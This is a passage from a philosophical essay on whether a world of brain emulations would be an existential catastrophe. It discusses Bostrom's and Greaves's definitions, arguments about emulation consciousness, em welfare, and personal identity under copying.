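The paper's example of a suitable function is tanh, which starts out as almost a straight line and flattens just below 1. If we first divide each total by 10 trillion, A scores 0.62, C 0.96, B 0.98 and D almost exactly 1. The order is the same as before, but B now has 98% of the value of D, too much to count as a catastrophe by comparison. If we divide by 100 trillion instead, B has only 22% of the value of D. So B avoids counting as a catastrophe only if the ceiling is low enough, and according to the paper, a bounded view of this sort doesn't give strong grounds for treating all large, flourishing futures as nearly equal.

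### Bostrom's definition, word by word

Many writers call the worst outcomes "existential catastrophes", a term that sounds as factual as "earthquake". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) introduced it by defining an existential risk as one that could "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Almost every part of this definition affects whether an em world counts as a catastrophe.

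"Earth-originating intelligent life" includes much more than humanity. Ems belong to it because they start out as copies of human minds, so C does not count as an extinction even though every biological human dies. Other definitions refer to humanity but are similarly broad. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a forum post about his definition, explains that it covers humanity's "descendants" as well as *Homo sapiens*. Caplan and Hanson disagreed about whether ems are our descendants.

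Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why to use a wide term. If humans evolved into another species, or if genetically enhanced people or AIs took our place, this "need not be a catastrophe from the impartial point of view". Greaves thinks humans matter so much more than other species on Earth because they are intelligent and have an unusually high capacity for well-being, and successors could have both traits. Where the successors live doesn't matter either, but flourishing aliens elsewhere would not make the end of life from Earth any less of a loss.

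Greaves adds one word to the definition, making it Earth-originating, intelligent and *sentient* life. On Bostrom's wording, a world of ems that solve problems but feel nothing might still count as a world where intelligent life survives. On Greaves's wording it would be an extinction. (She allows one exception, where unfeeling AIs take over and then create large numbers of beings with good lives.)

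Counting annihilation as a disaster also assumes that existing is better than not existing. Bostrom notes that if it were better not to exist, humanity's voluntary extinction should not count as an existential disaster. The same reasoning applies to B and C when em lives have a quality of −0.1. Ending either world early would prevent more misery than happiness, so a total utilitarian could not object to its extinction on the usual grounds.

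The survival of ems does not guarantee a good result, however. Bostrom describes a single upload that makes itself vastly more intelligent, takes over the world and prevents anyone else from uploading. He assumes that a successful upload keeps the original person's memories, values and consciousness, so intelligent life survives in this scenario. He still counts it as an existential disaster, because a world shaped by one selfish person's preferences would probably achieve only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable.

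Whether something has curtailed life's "potential" depends on what life had the potential for. Bostrom made this reliance on values explicit in a later version of the definition by referring to potential for "desirable future development". In 2002 he took the desirable outcome to be a posthuman civilization, and he called a permanent failure to reach one a "crunch", even if humans lived on. The causes he listed include a world government that halts progress and technology that proves too difficult. So A, in which 100 billion more people live ordinary good lives, could be an existential catastrophe on this definition. That would put Caplan's paradigm of a future worth protecting in the same broad category as the extinction of all life.

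The word "potential" is also ambiguous, and Greaves considers several ways to make it precise. If it means the best future that is still possible, hardly anything can reduce it. She imagines a world dictatorship that is almost sure to last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of falling. The best future is still possible, but we would surely want to call the takeover a catastrophe. Similarly, B might have a 1% chance of eventually turning into D, which would raise its expected value only from 21.9 to 23.7 trillion.

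Greaves also considers measuring potential by how well things would go if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. This works badly for dictatorships, which are catastrophic because people will not act that way. Most em worlds would also not count as catastrophes on this measure. Hanson's ems are poor because nobody can coordinate to limit copying, and assuming everyone will behave ideally removes that problem. Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability.

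"Permanently" matters because Hanson's em era would last only a year or two. If B then had an even chance of developing into D, its expected value would be 111.9 trillion, or 55% of D's, and its poverty would be a stage on the way to something better. But requiring permanence could also exclude temporary horrors. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and tortures them all, after which life returns to normal. The loss might be as large as in human extinction, but it would not be permanent in the usual sense. A brief and miserable em era could resemble this. If ten trillion ems lived at a quality of −0.1 and humans then carried on as in A, the total would be −12.7 trillion, which is worse than immediate extinction. Greaves includes permanence in her preferred definition because the realistic cases she knows of last for the whole future, but the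 em world may be an exception.

That leaves "drastically". Greaves suggests that losing 90% of the value at stake would be a natural threshold, but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. Compared with D, C loses 90.1% and B loses 89.2%. At the higher threshold, the death of every biological human is just enough to push the em world over the line. At the lower one, both are catastrophes. (The world without ems loses 96%, so it qualifies either way.)

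Bostrom was unsure whether B would be an existential disaster. In an appendix, he describes how competition among uploads and machines might gradually eliminate "hobbyists", who spend some of their resources on things that don't pay. Biological humans would be hobbyists, and so would any em who insisted on leisure. If nearly perfect property rights protected them, they would keep what they had while their share of the whole shrank, roughly as in B. Bostrom says this "may or may not qualify", depending on how much value is lost as other types come to dominate. He feared that without such protection the hobbyists would die out, which for biological humans means something like C. He thought property rights that strong would be hard to enforce over cosmic distances.

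### The effect of what we expected

Greaves's preferred definition compares an event with what we could reasonably have expected beforehand, rather than with the best possible future. An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity, where "humanity" again includes its successors. With E for expected value and α for the fraction that counts as large, the test is roughly:

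E(before) − E(given the event) > α × [E(before) − E(given immediate, painless extinction)]

In the example, immediate extinction scores zero, so an event counts as a catastrophe if it destroys more than a fraction α of the expected value. Suppose that before anyone builds ems, the only likely futures are A and D, but B happens instead. Whether B counts as a catastrophe on the total view depends on how likely D was.

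| Chance of D beforehand | Expected value beforehand (trillions) | Change when B happens | Verdict if α is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 104.6 | −79% | Catastrophe |
| 10% | 26.8 | −18% | A loss, but no catastrophe |
| 1% | 9.3 | +136% | The opposite of a catastrophe |

Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a name for the last of these, which Greaves discusses. An "existential eucatastrophe" is an event that raises expected value by about as much as humanity's future was already worth, or more. On these numbers, B is a catastrophe if the chance of D was above about 19% and a eucatastrophe if it was below about 2%. Two total utilitarians could therefore agree on every fact about B and still disagree about whether it was a catastrophe, because one of them had thought D more likely.

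Expected value also depends on how we describe the event. Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that ems are conscious. The expected value of C is then about 18 trillion, compared with 7.32 trillion for A, so replacing humans with ems looks like an enormous gain. If the ems feel nothing, C is worth only 0.008 trillion. Someone who defines catastrophe by the value actually lost would then call the replacement one of the worst events possible, even though nobody had grounds to expect it. On Greaves's definition, the event is a catastrophe if we describe it as "ems that feel nothing replace humans", but not if we describe it as "ems replace humans".

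Neither answer makes it safe to ignore the 10%. Bostrom points out that a risk can exist even if the feared event turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have, but he still considers the test an existential risk because nobody could rule this out given what they knew at the time. By the same reasoning, even someone who thinks ems would probably be conscious should accept that replacing humanity with them is an existential risk.

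The label matters in practice because Bostrom based a rule of thumb on it. The rule, Maxipok, says to maximize the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. It gives no reason to prefer D to B if B is okay, although D has nine times the value, and no reason to prefer B to extinction if B is a disaster. *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes Bostrom's acknowledgment that the concept is less useful when plausible futures vary continuously from bad to good. The paper argues that they do, and that ignoring the futures in between can lead to harmful choices. Its example is a world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction but permanently make civilization 5% less valuable. Maxipok favors the government, even though the loss is about five times the gain.

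Bostrom's possible answer was that any sufficiently good civilization may improve over time until it is close to the best. If so, B would turn into D and the gap between them would not matter much. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that a civilization could get stuck. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Competition could have a similar effect in an em economy without a dictator if ems who devoted resources to improving their lives kept losing their jobs to ems who didn't.

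### Redrawing the definition

Greaves's definition assumes that premature human extinction would be enormously bad. Some person-affecting thinkers reject this assumption. Greaves says that anyone who does will probably need a different benchmark, but she leaves open what it should be.

A person-affecting version might define a catastrophe as an event that takes away a large fraction of the good life that people now alive could otherwise expect. A humanist could keep the rest of Greaves's definition but count only the value of biological human lives. If everyone expected A, the three versions classify the em worlds as follows.

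| Whose years count | Change from A to B | Change from A to C |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | +199% | +173% |
| Those of people alive now | +275% | −97.5% |
| Those of biological humans | −74% | −99.9% |

On the total view, both em worlds are eucatastrophes, including the one in which every human alive today dies within a year. On the person-affecting view, B would be a eucatastrophe and C a catastrophe. On the humanist version, C is a catastrophe, but B's classification depends on the threshold, because 74% lies between the two thresholds Greaves suggests.

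Even if we change whose lives count, we still have to choose a benchmark. Bostrom pointed out in 2002 that many people would want a desirable posthuman world to include as many as possible of those now alive. By that standard, even a smooth transition in eighty years would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died first. He said that whether to adopt this standard was a deep problem about values, which he did not try to solve.

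At the 1,400-year life expectancy in Bostrom's paper on superintelligence, 8 billion people would live a total of 11.2 trillion years. By that standard, B achieves 11% of what was possible for existing people and A only 3%. An ordinary human lifespan then counts as a catastrophe, just as an ordinary human future did on the total view. In the same paper, Bostrom describes individual mortality as the salient risk from a person-affecting perspective, and existential risk as central from an impersonal perspective, which also considers possible future people. A person-affecting thinker may do better to drop the concept of existential catastrophe and talk about deaths.

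Humanists have more reason to keep the concept, but they need to say what they mean by humanity. Finneron-Burns argues in *'Humanity'* that how we should respond to the threat of human extinction often depends on what we take humanity to be, which depends on what we value about humans. Someone loyal to the biological species would replace "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "human beings", which would make C an extinction. Someone who values friendship, play and raising children might count ems as human for as long as they kept these things. On that definition, if employers edited enough of these things out of ems, humanity could die out even though every em survived. Someone who wants to preserve the present human way of life might regard its disappearance as a catastrophe even if something better replaced it.

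Greaves wants a broad reading of "humanity" partly to avoid a "fetishization of species boundaries". A follower of Bernard Williams would say that loyalty to one's own kind needs no defense, and that calling it a fetish assumes the impartial point of view Williams rejected. But Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could in principle count as an existential catastrophe, so a humanist could argue within her framework that the human species, or a human way of life, has value of its own.

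Someone can use the humanist's narrower term without sharing the humanist's alarm. Greaves observes that people with different values can agree on which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they would be, or agree that all such events are terrible but disagree about which ones qualify. She sees no clear advantage in either. If the term means the end of the human species, Hanson and Caplan can agree that C is an existential catastrophe, though Hanson will add that it is far from the worst thing that could happen. If it means the loss of most of the future's value, Caplan will say that C is one and Hanson will say that it isn't.

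## Would emulations be conscious, and would their lives be good?

The worked example assumed that ems are conscious. If they aren't, their years add nothing to the total view's sum, and the world without ems moves from last place to first. If we are unsure, the em world with secure human property has a higher expected value than the world without ems only if ems are more than about 27% likely to be conscious. For the em world where biological humans die out, the threshold is about 37%.

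Humanists have less to mourn if ems really feel friendship and enjoy jokes. Even someone loyal to biological humans would owe conscious ems more consideration than they owe machines. On the strictest person-affecting view, almost no ems count, so whether ems are conscious matters only for people alive today who upload. It could matter more to them than anything else, because an upload that feels nothing gives them no extra life.

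### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The best-known argument that ems would be conscious comes from the philosopher David Chalmers, in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He admits that nobody has any idea how a silicon system could be conscious, but the same is true of neurons. He knows of no difference in principle that would let one have experiences and not the other, so he thinks we should assume by default that both can.

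He then imagines tiny robots replacing the neurons in someone's brain. A robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns how that neuron responds to its inputs, and takes its place, sending the same signals to the neighboring cells. The robots continue until no neurons are left. Each new part does exactly what the old one did, so the person behaves as she would have anyway and still says that she is conscious. What happens to her experience as her neurons are replaced?

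Her experience might vanish all at once, so that replacing a single neuron would end a rich mental life. We could then replace that neuron in ten smaller steps and ask the same question. Either her experience fades over those steps, or it vanishes when an even smaller part is replaced, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely.

Her experience might instead fade gradually. Halfway through, she might see only in black and white but still describe sunsets in detail and believe that nothing had changed. She would be badly wrong about her own experience even though her mind seemed to work perfectly. Chalmers finds this implausible too, so he concludes that her experience would most likely stay intact throughout, and that a complete upload would be conscious.

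The fading case seems to be the weakest part of the argument. In Chalmers's example, the woman's reports and beliefs come from the mechanisms that the robots preserve, so they would stay the same whether or not her experience did. People can also be badly wrong about what they experience. Some people who go blind after a stroke insist that they can see. But they bump into furniture, whereas the woman would make no mistakes that revealed her condition.

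The argument also assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, and it covers only perfect copies. Early ems would probably be imperfect. Hanson wrote in 1994 that brain models not quite good enough would probably go crazy or attempt suicide, for example because they failed to reproduce how hormones regulate emotion. If Chalmers is right about perfect copies, some of these imperfect ems might be conscious too, and their lives could be awful.

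### Why biology might matter

Biological theorists of consciousness hold that no nonbiological system can be conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't get anyone wet, so we shouldn't assume that a simulation of a brain produces experience. Chalmers replies that some properties do carry over into a simulation, since a simulated computer is still a computer. He thinks consciousness carries over too, because it depends on how a system's parts affect one another and not on what they are made of. The comparison with storms can't settle whether he is right, so he needs the replacement argument.

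According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, whatever program the system runs. On this theory, an ordinary computer running a perfect brain emulation would have almost no consciousness, because its chips are physically organized nothing like a brain, but a machine with circuits wired like neurons might be fully conscious. Chalmers allows the new parts to be either silicon circuits inside the skull or processes on a distant computer that communicates with the brain by radio. A supporter of Tononi's theory could accept Chalmers's conclusion for the circuits and reject it for the computer, although the patient would behave the same way in both cases.

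In 2025 the neuroscientist Anil Seth argued that a brain doesn't divide neatly into software and hardware. A neuron has to keep itself alive, and its signaling can't be separated from its metabolism. Seth suspects that experience is rooted in how brains regulate living bodies. If so, a device could send all the right signals and still lack experience. An em's designers could simulate the metabolism as well, but Seth could answer that a simulated metabolism doesn't keep anything alive.

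Brain research has not resolved the dispute. Also in 2025, a large collaboration reported an experiment that tested integrated information theory against the global workspace theory, which explains consciousness by the way information spreads across the brain. The results contradicted important predictions of both. Even if one theory had clearly won, we might not have learned much about ems, because every human brain has both the organization that Chalmers thinks matters and the living cells that Seth thinks matter. To find out which matters, researchers would need something with only one of them, and they would have to rely on its own report of whether it was conscious.

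Most recent work on digital minds is about AI systems that are not copies of brains. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues, for instance, look for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a global workspace. An accurate emulation would have many of these features because it copies a brain that has them. But they adopt the working assumption that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, which biological theorists deny.

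Chalmers predicts that partial uploading would convince most people that uploads are conscious. Once people's friends and relatives had replaced parts of their brains and still behaved normally, few would seriously think that they felt nothing. He may be right, but people would be just as convinced if the uploads behaved normally and felt nothing.

### What Caplan's verdict rests on

In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan asks why "mere simulations" would be conscious. He doesn't argue the point there, but much of his view of the em world depends on it. Caplan (2016) predicted that a large majority of ems would effectively be slaves with little human personality. For anyone who shares his doubts about consciousness, he wrote, this is "a great outcome", because humans would be fabulously rich and safe, and ems would feel no more pain than paper in a shredder. He had already said on Econlib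 that he hoped the em world would come, though he thought it astronomically unlikely.

So Caplan objects to human extinction, not to an em world as such, and he thinks that obedient ems would pose no serious threat of extinction. Persuading him that ems are conscious would not necessarily move him closer to Hanson's rating of 5. Unless he also changed his mind about how owners would treat ems, he would then expect trillions of suffering slaves. To agree about the em world, the two economists would need to settle both whether ems are conscious and how their owners would treat them.

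One reader asked Caplan which part of a human mind an engineer would leave out to get a worker without consciousness. Another reader, commenting on Econlib, thought that engineers who could emulate a brain would surely know how to remove its self-awareness. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that is responsible for self-awareness and could be removed while the rest kept working. This is a good answer to that reader but not to Seth or Searle. On their views, an em could have every part of a human mind and still feel nothing.

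### Wages, whips and moods

If ems are conscious, we can infer little about their welfare from their low wages alone. They would be free from hunger and illness, and Hanson adds in the book that automation would leave most of them with at least modestly challenging work, and that poverty would hurt their pride less because nearly everyone around them would be poor too. On the book's website, Hanson says productive people are happier, and he expects successful ems to be unusually conscientious, agreeable and free of neuroticism. He also expects most ems to have the right to suicide.

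Hanson also points out that nearly all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago. Caplan replied on Econlib that a middle-class American would not feel better about a child's future on hearing that the child would be no poorer than most people in history.

Caplan's more serious objection is that the ems' owners could use pain to motivate them. Hanson had noted that employers today almost never do this, which suggests it doesn't motivate skilled workers. Caplan answered that free workers would quit, whereas Stalin's nuclear scientists, who could not quit and feared execution, delivered a bomb quickly.

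Caplan also explained in economic terms why slave owners have not relied on terror alone. An owner who doesn't know what workers can do may set impossible quotas and destroy a valuable workforce. If he threatens to kill everyone whose output falls below the 90th percentile, he has to kill 90% of them. But an em's owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives, see how much they produce, and then demand the same from every other copy.

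Hanson replied on Econlib that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labor. He thought ems were best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive today, and asked who believed torture would make those people more productive in the long run. Caplan said it would if they weren't free to quit.

Neither man had much direct evidence. The Soviet bomb is a single case, and Caplan acknowledged that slave systems often offered rewards as well as threats. Another of Hanson's arguments doesn't depend on whether pain motivates workers. If free ems will work for little more than the cost of their hardware, owning them brings hardly any profit. This holds only if slaves don't produce much more than free workers, so the argument is strongest for owners with no special talent for extracting effort. Supervision would also be difficult, because an owner who checked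 once a calendar day on ems running at a thousand times human speed would leave them alone for nearly three years of their time. Other ems would have to manage them, and one of Caplan's readers suggested that those managers would feel empathy for their workers, as human managers do.

An em could also be miserable without anyone threatening it. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against asking how we would feel if we had to work constantly and never saw our families again. Surveys suggest that people today are fairly happy, averaging 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4. But he thinks even people's current happiness is a poor guide, because the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery could easily adjust an em's mood. In a competitive economy, the owners of capital would choose the mood that earned them the most.

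If eager, joyful workers are best at most jobs, the em era could be close to paradise. But Bostrom also considers that happy people may waste time daydreaming, and that employers may get more from workers with a sullen or anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Human cheerfulness may have evolved partly to advertise health and good standing to others, in which case people may be happier than efficiency requires. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, 49 years away. He doesn't predict this, but he says we don't know it won't happen.

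If Hanson is right that nobody could redesign ems much, that would limit the damage. But tweaking a mood might take much less understanding than redesigning a mind, since people already use antidepressants without anyone fully knowing how they work. Such tweaks could also make ems happier. Even small effects on mood could reverse the total view's conclusion, as in the worked example.

### Lives that last an hour

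Many ems would be copies that live for only an hour or a day. On the total view, a pleasant hour is worth just as much in a short life as in a long one. Ending a copy reduces total welfare only by the welfare its hardware would otherwise have supported, so if another em uses the hardware next, the total may not fall at all.

If an ordinary person would rather skip an hour like a spur's, that is weak evidence that the spur's life is bad. Most of us would gladly sleep through a dull flight, which might suggest that the flight is worse than nothing, but we expect better hours afterward. Someone who knew the flight was the last thing they would ever experience might want to stay awake for it, and a spur's situation is closer to theirs.

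An em could still spend its hour dreading the end. In an online discussion, Hanson argued that any competitive future contains a lot of "death" if we define the word broadly enough, but that this hardly implies that individuals will often feel terror. He thought it would depend on their psychology and on how they understood what was happening. Selection would probably reduce dread, because employers would avoid copying people who panicked near the end of a task. But an em is better off only if it doesn't feel dread, and employers may not care whether it has just learned to hide it.

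### Does wanting to live show that a life is good?

Hanson made the comment about death while arguing with Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who disliked the whole scenario. Hanson said Armstrong seemed to think that the typical animal, and the typical human in history, had a life not worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see people like himself as rare exceptions, and he might wonder whether his own existence justified all his ancestors' suffering. Hanson suggested that Armstrong would most want to stop change, so that people very much like him stayed in charge.

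Armstrong replied that he would rather his ancestors' lives had been better than more numerous. He also said he wanted a great deal of change, with more excitement, freedom and fun. He would eagerly accept a world without mathematicians, men, white people or any copy of himself if that avoided a future full of death, with little individual choice.

Armstrong can make these replies and still grant that an em's life at subsistence is slightly good. He can prefer fewer, better lives, as many people do who reject the Repugnant Conclusion. Part of this dispute is therefore about values. But Hanson's defense of the em world also depends on the factual claim that trillions of ems would have lives worth living, and the main evidence for this is that they would want to live.

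If an emulated worker says they want to go on living, that is usually some evidence that their life is good. Suppose we think a group of workers is equally likely to have good or bad lives. If 95% of ordinary people would want to go on living when their lives were good, and 50% when their lives were bad, then a worker's yes raises the probability that their life is good to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50), or about 66%. Now suppose the only people copied are those who would say yes 99.9% of the time in either case. The probability then stays at 50% after a worker says yes.

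Hanson expects something like this selection. He could reply that the people selected may really enjoy a hard life. A cheerful workaholic on a subsistence wage may be having a wonderful time, and it would be arrogant to tell her otherwise. He could add that evolution also gave humans a strong desire to live. If that origin made the desire worthless as evidence of a good life, we would have to doubt that our own lives are good too.

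These are fair points, but evolution left plenty of variation in people's will to live. Many people stop wanting to live when things get bad enough, so when others still want to, that is some evidence that their lives are good. An em economy could remove much of that variation by copying the few people who would want to live however bad things got.

Others who discussed Hanson's scenario online raised a further objection based on wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward system. One of them recalled reading that scientists can make mice want such stimulation even when it is painful. If mice can want something they don't enjoy, ems might too. Addicts sometimes describe craving a drug they no longer enjoy. Selection for a strong desire to live could similarly produce minds that want to keep living without enjoying their lives.

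A defender replied that ems' wish to live is evidence, though imperfect, that their lives are good, and that wanting extra copies of themselves and wanting to run faster would be stronger evidence. The critic asked what could ever count as evidence against good lives, since ems who want copies will come to dominate the population however miserable they are. One answer was that it would matter who decides when to copy. If owners decide, the number of ems is not evidence of what the ems want.

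Even free choice is limited evidence that a life is good. A reader in the *Superintelligence 18* discussion pointed out that some people would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what would happen to the copy, because they wouldn't identify with it. Their consent shows only that they don't expect to suffer themselves. People also have reasons to stay alive that don't show their lives are good overall. In the discussion with Armstrong, a 56-year-old translator could not tell whether the good in their life so far had outweighed the bad. If someone proposed creating another person to live the same life, the translator would ask why on earth they would want to do that. But the translator had a husband, a cat and a holiday to look forward to, and did not want to die.

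Better evidence would come from ems not selected for their attachment to life. Researchers could scan a random sample of people, run the resulting ems under working conditions for a while, and ask them to compare those conditions with their earlier lives. If most of them wanted to quit, the enthusiasm of the commercial ems would be much less reassuring.

### When play and experience stop paying

Even if the first ems were conscious and happy, competition could change them. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) disputes the assumption that evolution tends to lead somewhere good. He describes two ways in which life could become more complex and capable while losing what we value about it.

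In the first, which he calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", people or uploads who spend time on art, friendship, sport and jokes lose out to those who only work. Bostrom imagines endless, repetitive labor aimed at improving the eighth decimal place of some measure of output. The workers are still conscious, but their lives contain almost nothing that makes ours worth having. (Scott Alexander's prediction that employers would edit ems leads to much the same place.)

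The second scenario, the "Mindless Outsourcers", starts when engineers learn to separate an upload's mental abilities into modules and connect them with modules from other minds. An upload might rent an arithmetic module that is better than its own, then a language module to express its thoughts, and later an executive module to manage its life. Uploads who prefer to do their own thinking are gradually outcompeted, like the hobbyists in his 2002 paper. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily, which creates pressure to standardize the rest. Eventually, a vast network of specialized modules may replace all human-like minds, leaving nobody to benefit from what it produces.

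Bostrom compares these networks to corporations. A corporation may be complicated and do clever things, but we usually assume it has no feelings beyond those of the people in it. A world that contained only such systems could be richer and more technologically advanced than ours and still have no one in it who feels anything.

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that play would survive among uploads just because it has always been useful. Dancing and joking may have evolved as costly signals, like a peacock's tail, which shows that the bird is healthy enough to grow it. First, many such displays help animals attract mates, but uploads reproduce by copying. Second, an auditor who could inspect a mind directly might verify its abilities more easily than by watching it dance. Third, some costly signals have little value in themselves. Chiefs in the American Northwest once competed by destroying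 their own wealth in public, and a future economy might keep displays of that kind but not music.

A total utilitarian would regard an economy without conscious experience as an almost complete waste, because it would contain no welfare, and an economy of joyless work as a great loss compared with what the same resources could have supported. Bostrom thinks this holds even if some happy people survive with their property intact, because the rest of the economy would take up resources that could have supported more good lives. A humanist would regret that friendship, art and play had disappeared or survived only in a small enclave. A person-affecting thinker would object if people alive today uploaded and then gradually lost their capacity for enjoyment, or if the new economy took the savings of those who hadn't uploaded. But if today's humans kept their wealth and lived well, someone with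 a strict person-affecting view would find little to regret.

Bostrom presents these scenarios as possibilities and does not claim that either is likely. Several observations could change how likely they seem. Outsourcing would look more plausible if modules from different brains worked well together. If each module worked only with the mind it came from, whole minds might remain the best workers. Long trials could test whether ems who play and rest continue to outperform those who don't, and economists could track whether ems who spend part of their income on leisure keep their share of the wealth.

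Hanson expects the brain's complexity to protect ems from losing major human capacities during their short era, though he thinks they may lose some of their inclination toward art, sex or parenting. But he also expects AI software to reach human level eventually, and in the 2014 excerpt Bostrom suggests that such software might have no need for pleasure or pain. Today's AI systems already do a great deal of skilled work without copying any human brain, so a worker doesn't need to be built like a person to be useful. It is much harder to determine whether any of these systems feel anything, since, as Chalmers notes, there is no "consciousness meter". If play disappeared from an em economy, people would probably notice long before they could agree on whether experience had disappeared too.

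## Is an upload the same person, and how should copies be counted?

Suppose an upload is conscious and likes her life. She remembers her childhood, loves her husband and believes she is the woman who walked into the scanning clinic that morning. If she is right, uploading may have given her centuries of extra life. But if she is a different person, and the clinic had to take the original woman's brain apart to scan it, then the original woman is dead.

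On a person-affecting view, a world in which biological humans die out looks far less bad if those humans survive as their uploads. Someone deciding whether to upload faces a gamble like the one in Bostrom's surgery comparison. If she expects 40 more good years as she is and 100 as an upload, she needs a better than 40% chance of surviving the procedure, but a patient with six months to live could accept odds of one in 200. A scan that left her brain intact would remove the danger, but it would not benefit her if the upload were only a copy.

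### Three accounts of survival

On psychological accounts of personal identity, a person continues as long as the right chain of memories, intentions and character traits continues. An accurate upload has all of these, so the woman survives. On biological accounts, she is a living human organism and ends when it dies, even if an upload has her memories. On a further-fact view, her survival depends on something beyond all the physical and psychological facts, such as a soul. An upload might or might not be her, and nobody could tell by examining it.

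Chalmers distinguishes replacing parts of the brain over time from scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. People often think that gradual replacement would preserve them and that scanning would only make a copy. If a clinic scanned a woman without harming her, she would not agree that her death would now be no loss because an upload had her memories. It is hard to see why destroying her brain during the scan would make the upload her. But a sharp line between the methods is also hard to defend, because robots could replace her neurons over a year, an hour or a millisecond and produce the same mind each time. On a biological account of identity, the pace makes no difference because no living organism is left at the end.

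Derek Parfit argued that identity is not what matters. He imagined surgeons dividing his brain and putting each half into a new body, so that two people woke up with his memories and character. He can't be both of them, because they are two different people, and nothing favors one over the other, so strictly speaking he is neither. But if only one half had survived, he would have counted that as ordinary survival, and the other half's survival can hardly turn it into death. The physicist Kent (2017), in *Replication Ethics*, quotes Parfit's short version: "Two does not equal zero." Parfit concluded that division would be about as good as ordinary survival.

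If Parfit is right, the woman at the clinic can ask whether the em will carry on her memories, plans and attachments without settling whether it will strictly be her. If it does carry them on, a person-affecting thinker can count its good years as a benefit to her. But Parfit's division example doesn't show that an upload has what matters in survival, because both of the resulting people have half of a living brain. Someone who cares about the survival of her brain could accept everything he says about division and still refuse to upload.

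Kent gives another reason to be cautious about the claim that identity is nothing more than psychology. Before anyone knew about DNA, a reasonable person might have said that being a child's father just meant playing the role. Genetics then revealed a further fact, which many people, though not all, came to care about. A future science of consciousness might similarly suggest, for example, that a person can have only one successor, even if two candidates work in exactly the same way.

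In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked other philosophers whether a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives or dies. A LessWrong post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the answers by specialism.

| Respondents | Number | Survival | Death | Question too unclear | No fact of the matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All philosophers | 1,016 | 27% | 54% | 5% | 4% |
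| Philosophers of mind | 91 | 34% | 52% | 4% | 2% |
| Philosophers of cognitive science | 37 | 35% | 51% | 5% | 3% |
| Philosophers of computing and information | 19 | 47% | 42% | 11% | 0% |
| Decision theorists | 12 | 42% | 8% | 8% | 17% |

(The rows for mind, cognitive science and decision theory come from a narrower set of departments, and the last two rows contain very few people.)

Twice as many philosophers chose death (54%) as survival. Yet 44% favored a psychological account of identity, compared with 19% for a biological account and 15% for a further-fact view. Some of those who hold a psychological account presumably doubt that an emulation would have any psychology to continue. The survey's respondents were more evenly split on a teletransporter that rebuilds a person out of new matter, with 35% choosing survival and 40% death. So part of the resistance to uploading seems to be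 about computers, and probably fewer than 54% would choose death if they knew the upload was conscious.

### Anna, Lefty and Righty

Copying creates a harder problem for person-affecting views, because their supporters have to say which of the resulting people are new. Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* uses a version of Parfit's case in which surgeons can divide Anna's brain and put the halves into exact replicas of her body, creating two people, Lefty and Righty. The numbers below give the welfare in each stretch of life.

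| Option | Anna before any split | Lefty afterward | Righty afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Split | 80 | Doesn't exist | Doesn't exist |
| Split A | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Split B | 10 | 90 | 10 |
| Split C | 10 | 60 | 60 |

If Lefty and Righty are both "extra", meaning that their happiness is no reason to create them, only Anna's stretch of life counts when we compare No Split with Split A. That stretch is 80 in No Split and 70 in Split A, so stricter versions of the view forbid the split, and looser ones allow us to refuse it.

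But Anna seems much better off in Split A. If Lefty alone had survived the operation, Anna would have had 70 units followed by another 100, and adding Righty takes nothing away from her. The appeal of person-affecting views comes largely from the principle that one outcome can't be better than another unless it is better for someone. No Split is not better for Anna, or for Lefty or Righty, who have wonderful lives in Split A. A person-affecting view that forbids the split therefore conflicts with this principle.

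If only one of Lefty and Righty is extra, there is no good reason to pick one over the other, because the two halves of Anna's brain might be exactly alike. A natural compromise is to give Lefty and Righty half weight each, either because each is "half-extra" or because one is extra and it is indeterminate which.

Split C is a problem for this compromise. With half weights it scores 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, which is less than the 80 for No Split, so we should keep Anna whole. Thornley argues that Split C is nevertheless better for her, using Split B as an intermediate step. If Lefty were the only survivor in Split B, Anna would have 10 units followed by 90, which is better than 80, and Righty's modestly good life does her no harm. Moving from B to C then takes 30 units from Lefty and gives Righty 50, which raises the total and makes the two equal. If B is better for Anna than No Split, and C is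 better for her than B, then C is better for her than No Split.

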